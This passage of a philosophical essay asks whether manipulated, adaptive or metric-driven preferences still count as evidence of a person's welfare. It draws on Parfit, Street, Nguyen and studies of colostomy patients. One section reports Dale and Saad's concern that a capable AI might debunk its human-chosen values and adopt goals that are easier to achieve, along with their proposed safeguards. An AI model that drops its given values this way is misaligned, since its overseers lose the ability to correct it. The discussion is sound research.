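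Rabinowicz also claims that our actual preferences settle what is valuable even in situations where we would have different ones. This offers some protection against people who want to change our preferences. A logging company could not make clearing the forests any better by persuading everyone to stop caring about them. Van Weelden makes no such claim. In his version, wanting something is enough to make it good for the person who wants it, so if someone gave Ronnie a desire to sit still, sitting still would become good for him.

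### A harmless addiction

Parfit's best-known objection to counting up satisfied desires involves an imaginary addiction. Someone proposes to inject you with a drug, after which you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful in themselves, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the rest of your life will go on as before. You would prefer not to become addicted, and once you were, you would prefer to be cured.

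This case is not very puzzling on the evidential view. Each morning you prefer an injection to the pain of going without, and that preference is good evidence that the injection is better for you than the pain. It is not evidence that life with the addiction is better than life without it. The relevant evidence for that is which of the two lives you prefer, and you would rather not be addicted.

The constitutive view has more trouble with altered preferences. Parfit calls a theory summative if it measures welfare by adding up all of a person's satisfied desires and subtracting the frustrated ones, each according to its strength. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug, and every morning you want another dose and get it. If that desire has a strength of 10, your wish not to be addicted has a strength of 1, and both count every day, the addiction adds 9 a day, or 3,285 a year. A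 summative theory therefore implies that whoever injected you made you much better off.

Requiring the desires to be informed makes no difference, because you know everything about the drug. The object reading doesn't help by itself, since the injections become good as soon as you want them. The injections have no value only if the preferences you had before the drug determine what is good. We also can't ignore all desires that people would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire. Parfit points out that if this desire didn't count, great pain would not be bad for her.

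Parfit's own solution is to count only global preferences, which concern a part of one's life considered as a whole, or one's whole life. You have already taken the morning desires into account in forming your preference about the addiction, so they don't count again. Christoph Fehige's theory of value gives another solution. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as not having the preference. He calls this antifrustrationism. Frustrating a preference is bad, but creating one and satisfying it achieves nothing. With the same numbers, the three ways of counting give these results:

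| Way of counting | Morning desires | Wish not to be addicted | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summative | +10 | −1 | +9 |
| Global preferences only | Not counted | −1 | −1 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Heathwood doubts that the summative result is wrong. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while she is having it. Someone who badly wants an injection, and knows that she is getting it, should therefore enjoy it. The "addiction" is then much like a daily craving for coffee, which is no misfortune if there is plenty of coffee. Heathwood compares the wish to be cured to the guilt of a person whose strict religious upbringing has made her averse to innocent pleasures. It would be best for her to lose the guilt, but if she can't, she should put up with it and enjoy the pleasures. This argument is persuasive if satisfying a strong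 desire is always enjoyable. If the addict feels driven to inject herself but doesn't enjoy it, Parfit's objection still stands.

Heathwood also finds the idea of a global preference unclear. This morning's injection is a part of your life that you can consider as a whole, so it isn't obvious why your desire for it should be left out.

Parfit's solution has another weakness that matters more for altered preferences. In his example, the drug doesn't change your opinion of the addiction. Suppose it also made you very glad, looking at your life as a whole, to be addicted. Your global preference would then be for the addicted life if you took the drug, and against it if you didn't.

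Parfit has a rule for cases where a choice changes the preferences we judge it by. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. Afterwards he would prefer whichever he had chosen, so if we judged only by the preferences he ended up with, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He therefore compares how strong his preference would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read the play, the play gives him the better evening. By this rule, a drug that made you glad enough to be addicted would make the addiction good for you.

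Antifrustrationism avoids this result, because even a new preference about your whole life adds nothing when satisfied. But it also implies that when a user of the app comes to love Spanish novels and reads them happily for forty years, satisfying that new preference adds nothing. On this view, someone with a thousand satisfied preferences and one frustrated preference has a worse life than someone with no preferences at all. If preferences are all that matters, a world full of people like the first would be worse than an empty one.

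Antifrustrationism may not rule out changing people's preferences. It gives no reason to create preferences in order to satisfy them, but it might give a reason to remove preferences that would otherwise be frustrated. That depends on whether a preference can still be frustrated after the person has lost it.

### Altering the preference

On the evidential view, changing what a person prefers can change what is good for her only indirectly, for instance by changing what she enjoys. But it can make her preferences worse evidence of what is good for her, as the counter did. The users still know their options and choose for their own benefit, but they have become worse judges of how much the app benefits them. Their enthusiasm is therefore a weaker reason to think the app is good, though this doesn't show that the app is bad. Other changes improve the evidence, such as when a user comes to prefer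 an evening with her neighbour because she has found out that she would learn faster that way.

On the constitutive view, changing a person's preferences can change what is good for them. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that one can satisfy a preference by making the facts fit it or by making it fit the facts. Zinke argues that the second way sometimes seems morally right. A man who longs to be taller, for example, might do well to stop minding his height. But anyone who accepts this needs to say whether the preferences that count are those he had before the change or after it.

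Heathwood tests the possible answers with an imagined offer from an eccentric billionaire. You would move to a city you don't like, take up a career that doesn't interest you, spend your time with people you don't want to know, and never see your family or friends again. You would also take a pill that gradually made you want all of this and stop missing your old life. Over the years, you would satisfy far more of your desires than if you had stayed.

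The new life is worse by the desires you have now, but better by the desires you would have in each life. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for him, though he would refuse it and doesn't think refusing would be irrational. An online essay, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, disagrees about a similar pill. It argues that taking the pill could be worse for a person who prefers to honour her present attachments, even if it led to greater satisfaction over her lifetime.

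Judging what is good for a person by the desires she actually has also creates problems. Someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine might love it if she tried it, and it seems wrong to say that her usual dull dinner is better for her. The verdict on the billionaire's offer would also depend on whether you accepted it. The new life would be worse for you than your old one if you refused, but better if you accepted, because your actual desires would then be the ones the pill gave you.

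The company that makes the app would face the same difficulty. If its managers accepted the evidential view, they could test the users' Spanish to see whether the counter had helped. Under the constitutive view, the test would be relevant only if the preferences that count include wanting to learn Spanish more than wanting to keep a streak. So the managers would first have to decide whether to go by what users wanted before the counter was added or by what the counter made them want.

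## What an altered preference still shows

On the evidential view, the managers of the Spanish app can ask whether what people wanted before the counter or what they want now is better evidence of what is good for users. The answer depends on what caused each preference, so the managers need not choose between the two preferences on principle.

### The tracking argument

The argument against relying on some altered preferences has two premises and a conclusion:

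1. A preference is evidence of what is good for a person only so far as it tracks the good, meaning that it would tend to be different if the good were different.
2. Some alterations make a person prefer an option whatever is good for her.
3. A preference produced in this way is therefore no evidence of what is good for her.

The first premise is that a judgment or attitude is evidence about something only if it depends on signs of that thing. In the online essay *The Bottom Line*, a curious person wants to know which of two boxes contains a diamond. She lists the signs on each box and writes that box B has an 85% chance of containing it. Her note is evidence about the diamond because she would have written a different number if the signs had been different. If someone had paid her to write "box B", she would have written it whatever the signs were, and a reader could learn nothing about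 the diamond from it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives the example of a doting mother who would admire her son whether he did one thing or its opposite, so a stranger can't learn from her admiration whether he has behaved well.

A thermometer illustrates the second premise. Suppose one on a wall reads 19°C until someone holds a flame under the bulb, and then it reads 60°C. The reading is correct for the liquid in the bulb, just as users who rate the app 9 really do want it that much. But the thermometer would read about 60°C in a cool room or a warm one, so the reading is no longer evidence of the room's temperature.

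A causal diagram shows what has changed. Each arrow means that a change on the left tends to produce a change on the right. Normally the arrows run like this:

what is good for her → her experience and judgement → her preference → what she says and chooses

An outside intervention that sets the preference cuts the arrow leading into it and puts another in its place:

the intervention → her preference → what she says and chooses

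What is good for her may still affect her experience. She may notice, for instance, that her Spanish has stopped improving. But such experiences no longer affect what she prefers. Her answers still reflect her preferences, so an honest survey can't detect the problem.

Many alterations are less drastic than this. If the flame always added exactly 40 degrees, anyone who knew that could subtract 40 to get the room's temperature. Similarly, if the counter added exactly one point to every user's rating, the managers could subtract that point and still compare lessons. The second premise is about alterations that leave no original response to recover.

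A preference isn't discredited just because it has some cause unrelated to the good. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt the theory of relativity. Similarly, a user may have installed a language app on a dare and kept it because her Spanish improved. Her preference still tracks the good if she would lose interest once the lessons stopped working.

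### How much evidence is left

Suppose options A and B are equally likely to be better for a woman, and she will prefer A with probability 0.8 if A is better and 0.3 if B is better. If we then learn that she prefers A, the probability that A is better is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%.

Now suppose there is a chance *m* that someone has made her prefer A regardless, and that *m* is the same whichever option is better. The probability becomes

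P(A is better, given that she prefers A) = [m + 0.8(1 − m)] / [2m + 1.1(1 − m)]

| Chance *m* that someone made her prefer A | Chance she prefers A if A is better | Chance she prefers A if B is better | Probability that A is better, given that she prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 51% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

An even chance of alteration removes about two-thirds of the support. It removes more than half because everyone who has been altered prefers A, but only 55% of the others do, so about 65% of the people who prefer A have been altered.

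But nobody in this example makes people prefer B, so a woman who prefers it must have escaped the alteration. The probability that B is better is then 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%, for any *m* below 1. So a user who chooses an evening with her neighbour despite the counter and the reminders gives the managers as much evidence as she would have before.

Changing someone's preferences can also improve the evidence. Suppose a friend corrects a false belief the woman has about the options, so that she now prefers A with probability 0.95 if it is better and only 0.10 if it isn't. If she prefers A, the probability that A is better is about 90%. The friend has altered her preferences, as the company altered its users', but has made them depend more on what is good for her. This would be true even if the friend had corrected the belief only to win an argument.

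### Losing a reason without gaining the opposite one

If we are certain that someone made the woman prefer A, the probability that A is better falls to 50% but not below. We have lost a reason to think that A is better without gaining any reason to think that B is. Philosophers, following John Pollock, call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. The philosopher McGrath writes that rebutters strike "against the target proposition itself", while undercutters strike against the connection between that proposition and the ground for believing it. McGrath also counts a reduction in support as defeat, so a 50% chance that the preference was altered is a partial defeater.

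In *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, Sturgeon describes a pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote. When 87% say Republican, she concludes that roughly 87% of Texans will vote that way. Then she finds out that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins. Her conclusion may still be true, but the poll no longer supports it.

The traditional explanation is that the coin flips give her a reason to deny that people answered as they did because of how Texans will vote. Sturgeon accepts the verdict about the poll but argues that this explanation has counterexamples. For the altered preference, the same verdict follows from the probabilities alone. At *m* = 1, the woman would be equally likely to prefer A whichever option was better, so her preference for A can't be evidence that either is better.

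*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts another example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You should stop trusting the belief, but you shouldn't conclude that it is false. (One species is native to Australia.) Similarly, the counter doesn't affect any other evidence that the app's lessons are good.

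### When someone chooses the preference

In the example so far, the person who alters the woman's preference favours A whether or not it is better. Someone who cares about her might instead try to work out which option is better and make her prefer that one. Her preference is then evidence again, but only because of that person's judgement, so how good a judge she used to be no longer matters. If he picks the better option 90% of the time, the option she prefers has a 90% chance of being better. If he does no better than chance, it has a 50% chance. If he usually picks the worse option because he earns a commission on it, her preference is evidence against the option she prefers.

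A father who gets his daughter to love swimming may have known that it would be good for her, so her love of swimming is some evidence that it is. But someone who has already heard the father's opinion shouldn't count the daughter's as separate evidence, because both come from him.

People once took a similar view of human nature as a whole. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher cited by Kahane, thought we should have more confidence in beliefs we form naturally, before we can reason or receive instruction. Kahane comments that this would be rational if an all-knowing and benevolent God had given us the tendency to form them. Without such a God, we have no reason to trust a preference just because it comes naturally.

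An alterer might also choose preferences because they are easy to satisfy. Suppose he always makes the woman prefer whichever of A and B is cheaper to provide. Her preference for A then shows only that A is cheaper. If cost is unrelated to benefit, the probability that A is better stays at 50%. But if the better option is the more expensive one in 70% of such choices, that probability falls to 30%, and satisfying her preference will probably give her the worse option. Even if we are unsure whether he has intervened, her preference counts against A once the chance that he has exceeds about 56%.

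This result depends on whether good things tend to be costly. We have some reason to expect this, because people have often already taken the options that are both better and cheaper, so the remaining choices trade benefit against cost. The app company's lessons, for example, cost far more than its counter. But water is cheaper than lemonade and better for the teeth. An optimiser that selects preferences for ease of satisfaction can do this kind of damage without being hostile, and AI researchers have studied "unriggable" learning processes, which a system can't steer in this way.

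### Checking against something else

The managers could look at what users said before the counter existed. Suppose a user preferred an evening with her neighbour to one with the app, but the counter has since made her prefer the app regardless of which is better. With the earlier figures, the old preference makes it about 78% likely that the evening with her neighbour is better, and the new preference doesn't change that probability. But an older preference isn't always better evidence. If she now prefers the app because a friend has corrected a false belief, the old preference favours her neighbour by odds of 3.5 to 1, while the new one favours the app by 9.5 to 1. To use an earlier record properly, the managers need to know why the preference changed.

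They could also ask people whom the counter hasn't affected. If three such people preferred A, it would be about 95% likely that A is better, provided they were as reliable as the woman in the example and had reached their views independently. A million altered users who agreed with each other would add nothing, because the alteration would have made them agree anyway. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit making the same point about our attitudes to time. Many people would choose a great pain in the past over a smaller one in the future, and this attitude has an obvious evolutionary explanation. We would all have it whether or not it was justified, so our sharing it doesn't justify it. Asking unaffected people also has limits, because they know less about a user's life than she does and something else may have influenced them.

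Other evidence doesn't depend on anyone's preference for the app. The managers could test users' Spanish, ask how well they sleep, and find out whether they still see their friends. The platitudes Hausman relies on are probably enough to interpret the results for health and friendship, but they won't settle whether someone should prefer novels to films.

A user who searches her own mind has a weaker check. When she asks herself whether she really wants to protect her streak, she relies on the very preference she is questioning. It will feel sincere whether or not the company produced it, so she can't use that feeling to judge which is more likely. She may find reasons for the preference, but the alteration may have influenced which reasons seem good to her. Kahane distinguishes finding a good reason afterwards from rationalising, where the bias that produced the belief also produces the justification.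 The two can be hard to tell apart by introspection. She would learn more by hiding the streak counter for a month and seeing whether she still wanted to open the app.

### If evolution altered everything

The tracking argument may rule out every preference as evidence, with or without a counter. It requires a preference to respond to the good before it can be evidence, but evolution and culture have shaped all our preferences, and neither is a process for finding out what is good for us.

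Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes a similar argument against evaluative realism, the view that some truths about what is good, or what we have reason to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including our desires and judgements. She begins with values that people hold in most times and places: that survival is worth pursuing, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay kindness. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants, and chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some of ours. She thinks evolution influenced our considered judgements indirectly, by shaping the basic tendencies behind them. If we had evolved more like lions, a male might have felt called upon to kill another male's offspring, and our considered morality would probably have reflected that.

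A realist can deny that these evolutionary pressures have any relation to the truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Without evidence, any particular set of values is very unlikely to be right, because there are a vast number of possible values, not just two options with a 50% chance each.

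We have to use some of our values to assess others. Street argues that if evolution distorted the values we started with, the values we used to assess them were distorted too. This is her reply to the realist who might say that we have corrected our values by reasoning.

The realist can instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value. Street calls this the tracking account, and thinks a rival explanation is better. On that explanation, a parent who felt that her child's hunger called for food would feed the child, and more of her children would survive, whether or not the judgement was true. This is simpler because it needs no independent truths about value. It is also clearer, since a realist who says that grasping such truths helped our ancestors survive still has to say how. And it explains why people tend to favour members of their own group over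 outsiders, a tendency that many of us now think mistaken. Street adds that culture, or any other influence, would raise the same dilemma if it had shaped our values extensively enough and a scientific explanation of that influence worked better without the realist's truths.

The objection may reduce our confidence in ordinary preferences, but it gives us no reason to trust preferences that the counter has altered. If evolution left our preferences with some connection to the good, the counter can still break that connection. If evolution left them with none, they were never a measure of the good, and the managers have even less reason to trust the altered ones.

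### Realist and anti-realist replies

Realists can reply that the threat is smaller than it looks. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, notes that evolution shaped our eyes and ears too. We trust those because a creature that can't see a predator is likely to be eaten, but debunkers argue that nothing similar seems to hold for values. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, disagrees with the debunkers. He argues that the main objections to a tracking relation between moral attitudes and moral facts are flawed, so realists can accept the second half of the dilemma.

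Some realists offer a more modest explanation. If health and the company of friends are good for us, and evolution made us want them because they helped our ancestors survive, then our preferences match what is good even if our ancestors never detected any truths about value. This explanation assumes some of the values in question, but so does every attempt to assess our values, including the attempt to show that evolution misled us about outsiders. It seems more reasonable to test our other values against the ones we are surest of than to give up all of them.

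Kahane, by contrast, doubts that evolution explains everything we value, because values differ a great deal between and within cultures, even among people who agree about the facts. If evolution influenced some values more than others, we should lower our confidence in each in proportion to that influence, as in the table when *m* is between 0 and 1. But he warns that the influence may extend further than critics of particular values suppose. For example, a philosopher may reject special concern for relatives as a product of evolution but keep an equal concern for everyone, which may itself be an extension of the evolved concern.

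Evolution also leaves particular preferences a good deal of room to respond to the facts. It may explain why a user likes company, but not why she prefers her neighbour's company to her cousin's, which depends on how each of them treats her. If company is good for her, that preference can still be evidence of which visit would be better. The counter threatens particular preferences like this one, because it can make her stay at home however kind the neighbour is.

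Street's answer is to give up realism. On the anti-realist view, our attitudes determine what is valuable, so there is no independent truth for evolution to have missed. A preference can still be mistaken on some versions of this view. In one, something is valuable for a person if her judgement that it is valuable would survive being tested against everything else she values. A user's wish to protect her streak might fail this test once she considered how much she cares about speaking Spanish and seeing her friends. The tracking argument then still applies, and the good that her preference should track is whatever passes the test.

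But anti-realism, like the constitutive view, gives less basis for calling thoroughly altered preferences mistaken. Street discusses a view on which a person's good is whatever she would want herself to want if she had full information. Suppose someone changed a woman's attitudes so much that, even with full information, she would no longer want herself to want a long life. On this view, a long life would no longer be part of her good, and her new preferences would accurately track it.

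One could try to prevent this by fixing the meaning of "good" to our current attitudes. Street replies that people with different attitudes could fix the word to theirs. When the two groups disagreed, they would mean different things by "good", and no independent standard would favour either meaning.

Her discussion of pain suggests that both sides may be partly right. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who has taken a miracle drug and now enjoys the sensation that used to hurt. It isn't plausible that the sensation is still bad for him. But he should let the leg heal, because he needs to walk to do most of the things that matter to him. The drug has changed whether the sensation is bad for him but not whether the broken leg is, so the fact that he likes the sensation is no evidence about whether he should let the leg heal.

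### Debunking arguments and AI systems

Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments mean for AI alignment, the problem of making sure that AI systems act on appropriate values. Many proposals take human preferences as the target. Even if a system can do what people prefer without deciding whether their preferences are correct, it may still have to assess debunking arguments, because people may want it to consider the best evidence, including evidence about where their values came from.

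Anti-realism may not avoid the problem either. Suppose moral truth is whatever people would accept after reflecting on all the facts. Suppose also that someone believes wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she learned how evolution produced it. Evidence about evolution would then count against her belief, even though no independent moral truth exists.

A capable system could also apply these arguments to its own values. Dale and Saad point out that it would know that people had chosen its values, and that people often influence others' values in ways that don't track the truth. It might reject its values as an adult might reject a strict religious upbringing. It might even look for debunking arguments against its present goals so that it could adopt ones that were easier to achieve.

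Dale and Saad therefore want AI systems to err on the side of changing their values too little. A safe system could become dangerous by responding wrongly to one of these arguments, and a correct response would not fix a system that was already dangerous for other reasons. The drawback of this caution is that a system with badly mistaken values would keep them for longer, so Dale and Saad also want people to be able to correct the system's mistakes.

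They tentatively propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. In a simple test, three copies of the language model GPT-4 might play a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. The experimenters would give them invented evidence that evolution had produced our belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget, which a single vote against would prevent.

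The members' agreement would be much weaker evidence if their errors had a common source. Three copies of one model share nearly all their training, even in different roles, so a mistake built into that training could bias all three votes. Dale and Saad suggest also using different designs and training data, which would help for the same reason as asking people who have never used the app.

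## Adaptation, value capture and manipulation

The users of the Spanish app came to want an unbroken streak because the company wanted higher ratings. But preferences also change when nobody is trying to change them. People may stop wanting something they can't have. Philosophers call a preference that has adjusted to a person's options an adaptive preference. In value capture, a person or group adopts a simplified metric in place of richer values. In manipulation, another agent shapes a person's preferences to suit its own aim. These can overlap, as in the app, where the streak counter is a metric that the company chose for its own purposes.

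### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to criticise utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

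Elster contrasted the fox with people who set out to change their own desires, which he called character planning. Stoics trained themselves to care less about wealth and reputation, and Buddhists practise to weaken their cravings. They knowingly act on a preference about which desires to have, whereas the fox doesn't notice that his desires have changed. Elster also thought that the fox tends to run down what he can't have, while a person who plans her character well tends to learn to value what she can have. An ascetic may give up food or company that he could easily have, so a lack of options can't explain why he stopped wanting them.

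Deliberately reducing a desire doesn't necessarily make the preferences that remain better evidence of what is good. If a merchant trains himself not to want money because he has noticed that getting richer never made him happier, his indifference reflects something he learned. But if he does it because he has just gone bankrupt, the same training might have worked even if money had done him a lot of good.

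The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with people who have adjusted to poverty or oppression. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were an especially deprived group. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable supply of clean water but did not consider themselves badly off. After a government programme taught them more about their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that a deprived person's contentment is poor evidence that she has what she needs. They want governments to look at what people can do and be.

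Other philosophers think preferences are too easily dismissed as adaptive. Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and he uses the person's own appraisal to identify them. Suppose a woman who lacked the talent to be a concert pianist now prefers teaching the piano to anything else. If she considers this preference and approves of it, the preference gives her good reason to teach. This test can fail because whatever altered a preference may also have altered the person's opinion of it. For example, a woman who grew up believing that she deserved very little might approve of wanting very little.

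Elizabeth Barnes argues that when disabled people say they are content as they are, they deserve the same trust as anyone else who is satisfied with their life. Others often discount this contentment as adaptation, but Barnes argues that they can do so only by assuming that disability is bad for a person, which is the point in dispute. Similarly, most men can't become pregnant, and nobody thinks that those who don't mind are deceiving themselves.

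Dale Dorsey calls adaptation a red herring. He takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. This is partly right. Suppose two women eat one meal a day and want no more, one because she has never been able to afford more and the other because she has taken up a fashionable diet. If eating so little is harmful, it harms both of them. But the origin of their preferences still matters to someone who is trying to learn from those preferences whether one meal is enough.

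A person's reasoning can also go wrong as she adapts. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some people change what their reasons mean. For example, the fox may once have used "sour" to mean "unripe" but now use it for any grape that hangs too high.

In other cases a person's reasoning is sound, but others draw the wrong conclusion from the preference. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, describes a dispute among feminist theorists. Some say that women who accept abuse are irrational, lack autonomy or are not acting in accordance with their identity. Others say that accepting it can be a sound response to the alternatives. If leaving would make the woman homeless, her preference for staying may be good evidence that staying is better for her than leaving, but not that the abuse is good for her or that she would refuse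 a safe home if offered one.

### What people would give up to avoid a colostomy

Medical researchers have measured how people's valuations of an illness differ depending on whether they have it. Much of this work concerns the colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes from the bowel into a bag. In the time trade-off method, a person imagines having ten years left to live with a colostomy and says how much of that time she would give up to live the rest without one. If she would give up two years, life with a colostomy has a value of 8/10, or 0.8, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. In a standard gamble, she says the highest risk of death she would accept for a cure. An answer of 20% also gives a value of 0.8.

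*Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients by post and 567 members of the public online. Surgeons had reversed the colostomies of 100 of the patients, restoring normal bowel function. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016) lists the results. Current patients valued life with a colostomy at 0.84, equivalent to giving up about 19 months out of ten years. Former patients valued it at 0.64 and the public at 0.63, or about 43 and 44 months.

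Boyd (1990) described life with a colostomy to five groups, whose valuations of it differed: rectal cancer patients with colostomies, rectal cancer patients treated with radiotherapy who had no colostomy, specialist doctors, and two groups of healthy people. *Decision-making strategies* reports a similar gap for kidney dialysis. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* reports a gap for severe states of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, but not for mild ones.

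| Condition | Value given by patients | Value given by others |
|---|---|---|
| Colostomy, time trade-off | 0.84 | 0.64 (former patients), 0.63 (public) |
| Colostomy, standard gamble | 0.92 | 0.80 (cancer patients without one) |
| Kidney dialysis | 0.56 | 0.39 (healthy people) |
| Severe Crohn's disease | 0.73 | 0.65 (public) |
| Mild Crohn's disease | 0.87 | 0.88 (public) |

Patients might seem to have adapted only because they are hiding their unhappiness or using the rating scale differently. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes tests of both possibilities. In one, interviewers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease. Half were told the call came from their clinic, and the rest thought it was a general survey of the area. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction. In another test, people with diabetes or emphysema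 rated their own illness and 26 other circumstances, ranging from dandruff to quadriplegia. They used the scale much as other people did, but ranked their own illness as less severe relative to the rest. In a third study, dialysis patients recorded their moods for a week whenever a handheld computer beeped. Their moods differed only slightly from those of healthy people.

People can become content with a condition and still prefer to be without it. The patients are in good moods, but the median colostomy patient would give up 18 months out of ten years for normal bowel function, and many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining time for normal kidneys. Loewenstein and Ubel also asked people to reflect on how their feelings about past events had faded. This made them rate life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly, but did not significantly change how much life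 they would trade, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. People seem to care about what they can do as well as how they feel.

These differences affect how health services spend money. Many services compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years they provide, which give more weight to a year of life the higher its value. Freeing someone from a colostomy for ten years gains 1.6 such years by the patients' figure and 3.7 by the public's. *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* warns that if patients' values reflect adaptation, relying on them can leave little justification for treating an illness. But the public has less knowledge and may not anticipate adaptation. In a lecture on health economics, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman noted that Britain, like most countries, consults the public. Kahneman (2008) argues that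 asking sighted people how bad it would be to go blind measures their fear of going blind.

The figures for colostomies give some support to Kahneman's suspicion. The gap is much smaller when patients answer general questions about their health and researchers attach the public's values to the answers. Jeong and Cairns cite a study in which this method gave 0.836 for people with a stoma (the surgical opening) and 0.870 for people without one. So the public may be reacting to the word "colostomy" more than to what life with one is like. But a general questionnaire may also miss problems specific to these patients, such as a leaking bag.

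Former patients have lived both with and without a colostomy, so they seem to be the best judges, and they agree with the public. But Smith and colleagues suspect that they misremember life with a colostomy and instead apply a theory of how it must have affected them. *Happily Hopeless*, a later study by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), suggests another explanation. It followed 71 people after a colostomy or a similar operation, 30 with a permanent opening and 41 with a reversible one. Over six months, average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 rose from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group. In the reversible group it went from 4.44 to 3.95, a fall too small to rule out chance. Both groups had similar trouble with symptoms. Perhaps people don't adapt while they expect to recover. If so, former patients may accurately remember a condition they never adjusted to.

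*Happily Hopeless* can't establish this, because only 33 people provided usable data at both the start and the end, and nobody could randomly assign patients to a permanent colostomy. But it makes the former patients' agreement with the public harder to interpret.

Even with perfect data, we would not know whose valuation is right. Current patients may know something the public doesn't, or they may no longer notice what they have lost. Whether a person who has stopped minding a loss has lost less also depends on what welfare is. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that no simple measure based on choices or happiness is enough, and that policy makers will have to combine the two differently in different contexts.

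### When people adopt the measure as their aim

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because these would leave them short of steps on their Fitbits, which are step-counting wristbands. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Steps were simply easy to count, and the Fitbits didn't measure the other things.

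According to Nguyen, value capture happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has rich or subtle values, or is still developing them.
2. Something in the surroundings, often an institution, presents a simplified version of one of those values.
3. The simplified version comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life, and they have not adapted it to their own situation.

Value capture can therefore be voluntary. People often buy a Fitbit because they expect it to motivate them.

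One of Nguyen's examples comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied rankings of American law schools. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* published its rankings, students often read about different schools' missions or visited the schools, and had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Schools that served poor local communities fell in the rankings, lost applicants and donations, and mostly gave up their old missions. The people who ran these schools may have kept their values and only responded to pressure, but many students came to care about the rankings themselves. Governments have also cared about their rank in the United Nations' Human Development Index, although no rewards depended on it and its designers published a long warning that it was a gross oversimplification.

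People can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and tired might aim for a daily number of steps, check after a few months whether she feels better, and try something else if she doesn't. Nguyen contrasts this with what he calls application capture, in which a person still describes her values as before but uses the metric to apply them. For example, an academic might sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge a paper's success by how often it is cited. Like the fox who calls the high grapes sour, she now applies the same words to different things.

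This can make a failing proxy look successful. Neth imagines a department that measures its success by counting publications. At first the count encourages more research, but eventually the staff flood journals with variations of the same paper. Suppose that over some period the count rises by 10 points while the quality of research falls by 4. If the staff give the count a weight of *w* when they judge how well the department is doing, and quality a weight of 1 − *w*, their judgement changes by

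10w − 4(1 − w) = 14w − 4

Staff who care only about quality will see a decline of 4 points. If they give the count even 30% of the weight, they will see a slight improvement, and if they give it half, a gain of 3 points. Suppose the university checks its metric by asking staff how things are going. Staff have started using the metric to answer that question, so their answers will rise with the count, and the university may mistakenly conclude that the metric is working better than ever. New staff who have never judged research any other way won't remember a time when they would have answered differently.

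Nguyen accepts that clear, shared values have benefits and that these sometimes outweigh their drawbacks. A metric may also be more accurate than the judgement it replaces. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so a man who aims at a lower reading may look after his heart better than one who goes by how he feels.

### Manipulation and persuasion

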